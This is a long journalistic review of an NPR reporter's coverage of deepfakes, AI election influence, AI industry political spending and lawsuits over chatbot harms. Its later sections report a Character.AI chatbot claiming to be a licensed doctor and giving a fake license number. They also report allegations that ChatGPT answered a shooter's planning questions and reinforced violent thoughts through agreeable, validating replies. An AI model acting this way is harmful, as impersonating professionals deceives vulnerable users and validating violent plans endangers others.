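In *YouTube will label AI-generated videos that look real*, Bond (2023) covered YouTube's November 2023 announcement that creators would have to disclose realistic video they had made or altered with AI. Those who didn't could lose their accounts or advertising income. People could also ask YouTube to remove AI imitations of their face or voice, though Bond noted that public figures might have to meet a higher standard. She mentioned similar rules at Meta and TikTok. She also reported that, according to experts, deepfakes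 were most commonly used to make pornography without the consent of the women depicted. Readers could easily have missed this point, since most of her other stories in this period were about politics.

The disclosure rule, which took effect in March 2024, relied on uploaders to report themselves, which someone who wants to deceive viewers won't do. YouTube has partly addressed this since May 2026 by adding a label when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator did not declare, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Creators can still change most labels they think are wrong, and a label by itself does not affect how widely YouTube recommends a video.

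### Spam, memes and foreign governments in 2024

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI-cloned voice of President Biden told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Within weeks, Bond reported that federal regulators had declared AI voices in robocalls illegal, that Meta would label some AI images, and that large technology companies had pledged to act against deceptive AI in elections (KUOW).

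Her May story about Facebook had little to do with politics. Casey Morris, a lawyer in Virginia, had returned to the site after a long break and found images of Jesus made of vegetables and a tractor, along with fake amputees asking for birthday wishes. Thousands of commenters seemed to think the pictures were real. For *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) had studied more than 100 pages that regularly posted such images. Some pages sent people to websites full of ads and others advertised products that did not appear to exist, but many had no clear way of making money. They concluded that the people behind the pages seemed to want profit or clout and were not pushing an ideology.

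Facebook's software helped the images spread by recommending some of them to people who did not follow the pages, which brought in more reactions and so more recommendations. Meta told Bond that it worked to reduce spammy content and gave users controls over their feeds (*AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why*, 2024). Bond gave a good deal of space to ordinary users, including a Los Angeles furniture designer who was tired of sifting through fakes to see a cousin's holiday pictures. Two harms kept coming up in her AI coverage, deception and doubt about genuine evidence, and this story added a third, clutter.

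Two days later, in *U.S. elections face more threats from foreign actors and artificial intelligence*, Bond (2024) reported on a Senate hearing about foreign interference. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said AI was helping foreign governments run influence operations that were larger, more sophisticated and harder to trace. Senator Marco Rubio asked who would tell the public that a video was fake in the last days of a campaign, and who would believe them. In Bond's account, Haines answered that sometimes federal agencies should speak up and sometimes state or local officials should, but she did not address who would believe them.

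In September, an intelligence official gave reporters more detail, calling AI an "accelerant" for foreign influence but "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Russia had made the most AI content about the election, Iran was using AI to write fake news articles in English and Spanish, and China had not used AI to try to influence the outcome. To do more damage, foreign operators would have to get around the safeguards in commercial AI tools undetected, build good models of their own, and get the content to the right people.

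Bond's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (Michigan Public, 2024) follows the briefing closely. It also mentions a Russian video, staged rather than generated with AI, in which a woman falsely accused Vice President Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Bond left out a useful qualification from ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), which intelligence officials released with the briefing. The update says the degree to which Russia's AI material had been released and spread "varies", so producing the most content did not necessarily mean reaching the most people.

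Domestic politicians were using AI much more openly. In late August Bond covered AI images that Trump had posted, including a fake Taylor Swift endorsement and Harris at a Soviet-style rally. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told her the pictures were "chum" for people who already followed a lot of slanted political news. He doubted that they would change votes but thought they might inflame people with extreme views. NPR also tested X's new image generator, which produced pictures of ballot drop boxes being stuffed. Connecticut Public's *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024) also includes an example of the liar's dividend outside court, in which Trump falsely claimed that the Harris campaign had used AI to fake the crowd at a rally.

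Bond often returned to the same few researchers. Farid appears in the LinkedIn, courtroom, DeSantis and memes stories, and Goldstein appears in the LinkedIn, Mollick and spam stories. Companies mostly answered in written statements. Farid is well qualified to say whether an image is fake, but Bond also relied on his judgement and a few examples, with no survey or experiment, to address whether fakes make the public trust real images less, which is a question about public opinion.

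### What the sources expected and what happened

In December 2024, Bond reviewed the year in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024), with reporting from India by her colleague Diaa Hadid. The table compares what people had told her, or said at the hearing she covered, with what she had reported by the end of the year.

| Source | Prediction or fear | Reported by December 2024 |
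|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2023 | Plausible misinformation in enormous amounts | Plenty of AI memes, many of them obviously artificial; nobody had a rigorous count |
| Rubio, May 2024 | A fake video of a candidate just before the vote | The feared wave of targeted deepfakes "didn't really materialize" |
| Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, August 2024 | Fakes meant to keep people from voting | One clear case, the Biden robocall in January |
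| Farid, August 2024 | People would start to doubt everything | Farid thought some had given up; no measurement |

A Democratic consultant created the Biden call, saying he wanted to raise the alarm about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and New Hampshire indicted him. Elsewhere, politicians and their supporters mostly used AI openly. An Indonesian party used it to make the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, appear to endorse its candidates. A trader in Jaipur told NPR that he enjoyed AI memes mocking the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi but had already decided how to vote.

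Outside evidence is broadly consistent with Bond's review. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found malicious uses of AI in most major elections but no good evidence that they measurably affected any result, Tech Brew (2024) reported. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international scientific panel that found just 215 cases of AI-generated electoral disinformation across 50 countries, and a review of 78 political uses of AI, half of which involved no intent to deceive. Meta's Nick Clegg called the impact on its services "modest and limited in scope" (Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, 2024), though Meta had an interest in saying so. All of these counts miss fakes that nobody caught, a point Zeve Sanderson of New York University also made to Bond.

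The headline's "polluted" is harder to justify. It echoes Farid, who told Bond that AI had not changed the outcome of the US election but had affected people's thinking. He may be right, but the article's only evidence for an effect on people's thinking is his impression. Farid also said he had gone into the year more worried about "death by a thousand cuts" than about one bombshell. That fits what he told Bond in August, but in 2022 he predicted deepfakes aimed at specific people.

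Campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterms, taking up the DeSantis team's approach. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May and at least 164 by early September, backed by just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the known total had passed 200 by late October and that no federal rule governed the ads. One lifelike video showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11" (eNCA, *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms*, 2026). Before the vote, experts were again worried that people would start to doubt real footage too, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026).

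## What has she covered since 2025?

Bond's title changed between the 2024 election campaign and the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term. The NPR Politics Podcast credited her as "disinformation correspondent" on October 24, 2024, and as "power and influence reporter" on February 4, 2025, according to WNYC's *Shannon Bond appears in the following*. Both episodes were about Elon Musk. By the October episode, he had given $75 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. (A super PAC is a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) By February, he was leading DOGE, a federal cost-cutting unit, and trying to cut $2 trillion from government spending.

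Bond had already covered Musk when he bought Twitter and when, as its owner, he sued researchers. The February 4 episode was about what he had achieved so far in Washington and his position there, since the White House had just announced, after questions about his role, that he was a "special government employee". On February 26 she joined a second discussion, about what DOGE's proposals meant for the millions of federal workers. By then DOGE faced lawsuits and resistance from other agencies.

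Most of Bond's 2026 work covers what AI companies want from government and the demands they face from governments and injured families. NPR's current biography of her, which focuses on technology, politics, power and influence, fits this work better than the older biographies that some member stations still print. A radio transcript from April 2026, Summers and Bond's *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT*, ends with a note calling her a business correspondent, and other stories from that spring carry a biography about misleading narratives and false claims.

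### AI money in the midterms

In June 2026, Bond and Eric McDaniel, who covers Congress for NPR, reported that super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races. The figure came from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. KVCR's *Stories by Shannon Bond* dates the story to June 22, the day before a New York primary that had become the most expensive test of this spending. NPR later added the primary's result and last updated the story on August 24, under the headline *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The updated story still uses the $43.3 million figure from June.

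Two opposing networks had spent about $40 million of it. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. It wants national AI standards and opposes policies that it believes would stifle innovation or help China. Public First had spent $16.6 million. Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, gave $20 million in February to a related nonprofit, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI rules without adequate national safeguards. NPR describes both sets of groups as "linked to the two companies", which leaves out that Anthropic gave as a company, while the other side's main donors were an investor in OpenAI and one of its executives.

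The New York race was for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-sponsored a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future's groups paid for ads against him, including one that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Anthropic-backed groups spent millions supporting him, but he finished second.

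The totals for this race differ within the same article. According to the updated text, AI and tech groups spent more than $29 million for and against Bores, including more than $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A photo caption still gives $15 million for those groups, the figure that Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* gave before the vote.

The effect of the spending is unclear. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI law without attracting the same attacks, so a supporter of the law still won. Before the primary, Bond and McDaniel wrote that the ads seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile. They kept that sentence after he lost, and neither version of the article includes polling to support it. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, gave them a more convincing explanation of the motive. She said one junior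 member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but a defeat could frighten other candidates considering the same position.

Silicon Valley used to fund politics mainly through executives' personal donations and corporate PACs, according to Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade. She told NPR that the more aggressive spending was "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races.

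OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia also spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, more than all the AI super PACs had put into congressional races by June. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled, to $1.02 million. Yet Congress had hardly begun to write the rules they were fighting over. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech industry policy group, told NPR he saw "little energy" going into drafting federal standards before the midterms.

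The updated story ends by disclosing that Anthropic financially supports NPR. Michigan Public's copy of the earlier version doesn't include this disclosure. Readers need it because the story is about Anthropic's fight with its main rival, although the article doesn't obviously favor either company. It quotes White's view that the political conflict mirrors the companies' commercial competition.

### Chatbots and the law

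Bond's other main subject in 2026 was whether AI companies are responsible when users of their chatbots come to harm or hurt others. She reported on four legal actions the day officials or lawyers announced them, before any court had tested the claims.

On April 21 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University a year earlier. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), by Bond and Tristan Wood, Uthmeier said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun to use, what ammunition it took and when to go to campus to find more people. Prosecutors had told him that a human who gave such advice would face a murder charge. He admitted he was unsure whether OpenAI could be criminally liable. His office demanded the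 company's policies and training materials on threats of violence, going back to March 2024.

OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". That defence is reasonable for the questions about ammunition but weaker for the conversation as a whole, because individually harmless questions can reveal a plan when the same person asks them together. A central issue is therefore what OpenAI's systems detected. The company has said that it flags some conversations for human reviewers and sometimes alerts the police. Bond told listeners that week that nobody outside the company yet knew whether it had flagged this account before the attack. OpenAI gave the police information about the account afterwards.

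Bond attributed the claims to Uthmeier more carefully than some of the text around her reporting did. The radio transcript's headline states as fact that two mass shooters "used ChatGPT to plan attacks". Bond and Wood wrote "accused gunman", while the Florida Attorney General's Office called the defendant "the gunman who opened fire" in its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

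On air, Bond covered how companies design chatbots as well as when they should call the police. Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute, told her that chatbots are built to be agreeable and validating, which can be dangerous for a user who is spiraling or considering violence. Alondra Nelson, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, wanted companies to disclose more about how they design and test their products, so that lawsuits and investigations are not the only way the public learns about failures.

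Florida's second action was a civil suit filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, Bond reported that it was the first lawsuit a state had brought against the company over ChatGPT's alleged failings. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while knowing it was dangerous. It also alleges that the company aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children to a product that "feigns human compassion". Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, and Uthmeier said penalties might reach billions of dollars. OpenAI pointed to its protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age. The complaint calls those protections inadequate.

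Pennsylvania chose a narrower claim. In May it sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to fictional characters, for breaking the state's medical licensing rules. A state investigator had told a character named "Emilie" about feeling sad and empty. According to the lawsuit, as told in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026), the chatbot:

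- brought up depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment;
- answered, when asked if it could judge whether medication might help, that this was "within my remit as a Doctor";
- claimed a degree from Imperial College London and a license to practice in Pennsylvania, and supplied a fake license number.

Character.AI would not discuss the case, but told Bond that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers, including warnings not to rely on a character for professional advice. A court will have to decide whether a disclaimer is enough when the character produces a license number. Pennsylvania's case is simpler than Florida's because the state doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused anyone's illness or death. It wants a court order to stop the practice on a service with more than 20 million monthly users, according to Commonwealth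 of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Character.AI had settled several families' lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises in January, on undisclosed terms.

### The Tumbler Ridge complaints

The most serious allegations about decisions inside a company concern a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Authorities say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the school, and then herself.

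OpenAI does not dispute that it banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and that it did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. In April Altman apologized to the town for not alerting law enforcement.

That month, families of seven victims sued OpenAI. In NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, Geoff Brumfiel reported their claim that the chatbot was a defective product that had reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts when it should have challenged them. He also quoted Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who opposes this approach. Goldman said that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that suits like these amount to regulating speech.

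On September 2, thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) focused on the new allegations. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

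One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand. The same sentence further qualifies the claim by saying the decision was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command". Bond quoted all of this but did not explain the legal phrase, which readers might take for a statement of evidence. She did say that Lehane is not a defendant.

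Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the most damaging allegation, telling Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said they report to him instead, and that political and public relations factors play no role. Bond quoted nothing from him on whether the investigators recommended calling the police. In April she had told listeners, citing Canadian court filings, that staff did recommend it and company leaders decided against it. The remaining dispute is over who those leaders were and why they said no, which internal records should be able to settle.

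Bond also interviewed Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that looks for AI risks. He argued that companies should be required to report violent threats because "the only people looking at safety systems" now are those who profit from them. His experience is useful evidence of how the team worked, but it predates the June 2025 decision.

NPR reviewed court filings and found that people had already brought more than 30 suits against AI companies over physical or mental harm before these thirty. Most involved ChatGPT. The filings show how fast the litigation is growing, but not how often chatbots cause harm, which depends on the facts of each case and on how many people use them without trouble.

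### OpenAI's image and the government's demands

Lehane's job had come up in April, in a much lighter story about OpenAI buying TBPN, a daily three-hour tech talk show. Its interviews are friendly, and the hosts bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. The show had around 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers. Bond explained in NPR's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) that its value lay in its audience of founders, investors and executives. Altman called it his favorite tech show.

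OpenAI promised that TBPN would stay editorially independent, but in the same announcement described the purchase as part of its communications strategy. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, saw a risk that viewers would stop taking the show seriously if they came to think of it as a public relations vehicle. Bond compared the purchase with older examples, such as the television series that General Electric sponsored in the 1950s with Ronald Reagan as presenter. TBPN would report to Lehane, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), a detail that Bond left out and that would have strengthened O'Mara's point.

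Bond also covered Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. The company wanted to keep limits on military use of its AI because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop the limits, according to Hendrix (2026), in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Amodei refused. Brumfiel and Bond (2026), in *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards*, reported that the company risked losing access to lucrative military work.

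Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could keep military contractors from working with it (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). NPR revised Bond and Brumfiel's next article as this happened. *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud*, published by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks edits to news stories, shows the changes. The article had opened with Altman, the head of Anthropic's chief competitor, saying that he shared Anthropic's "red lines" on military use, and the revised version opened with Trump's order.

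About three months later the administration was asking AI companies to cooperate. On June 2, the day after Florida sued OpenAI, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, but the White House called off the signing in May over worries that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Bond and Shivaram (2026) traced the change of attitude largely to Anthropic in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. In April the company had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed officials.

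The order is narrower than the headline's "AI safety order" suggests. Its main provisions concern cybersecurity, such as benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities, a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities, and better defenses for government systems. It would not have addressed a chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist. Bond and Shivaram made its other limit clear by quoting the passage that rules out any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. They did not say whether any company had agreed to take part, and they quoted no outside expert on whether 30 days is long enough to test a model.

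### Election falsehoods in 2026

Bond's stories in the summer and fall of 2026 ranged from regulators' pressure on social media companies to a deal over American nuclear reactors and fuel for Saudi Arabia. She also covered two subjects from her years on the disinformation team.

Bond covered Trump's claim that the country's voting systems are vulnerable to being "rigged and stolen". According to NPR's summary of the story, he offered no new evidence of a single fraudulent vote in any election. The wording is careful, because evidence of a security flaw in a voting machine would be a reason to fix the machine, but it would not show that anyone had used the flaw to steal an election.

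The other was Russia. Researchers who track influence operations told Bond that Kremlin-backed groups were again using tactics they had used to spread distrust in earlier elections in the United States and elsewhere. Two years earlier, researchers had told her that many of the Russian campaigns they exposed had reached few real people, so the return of these tactics doesn't show that they had become effective.
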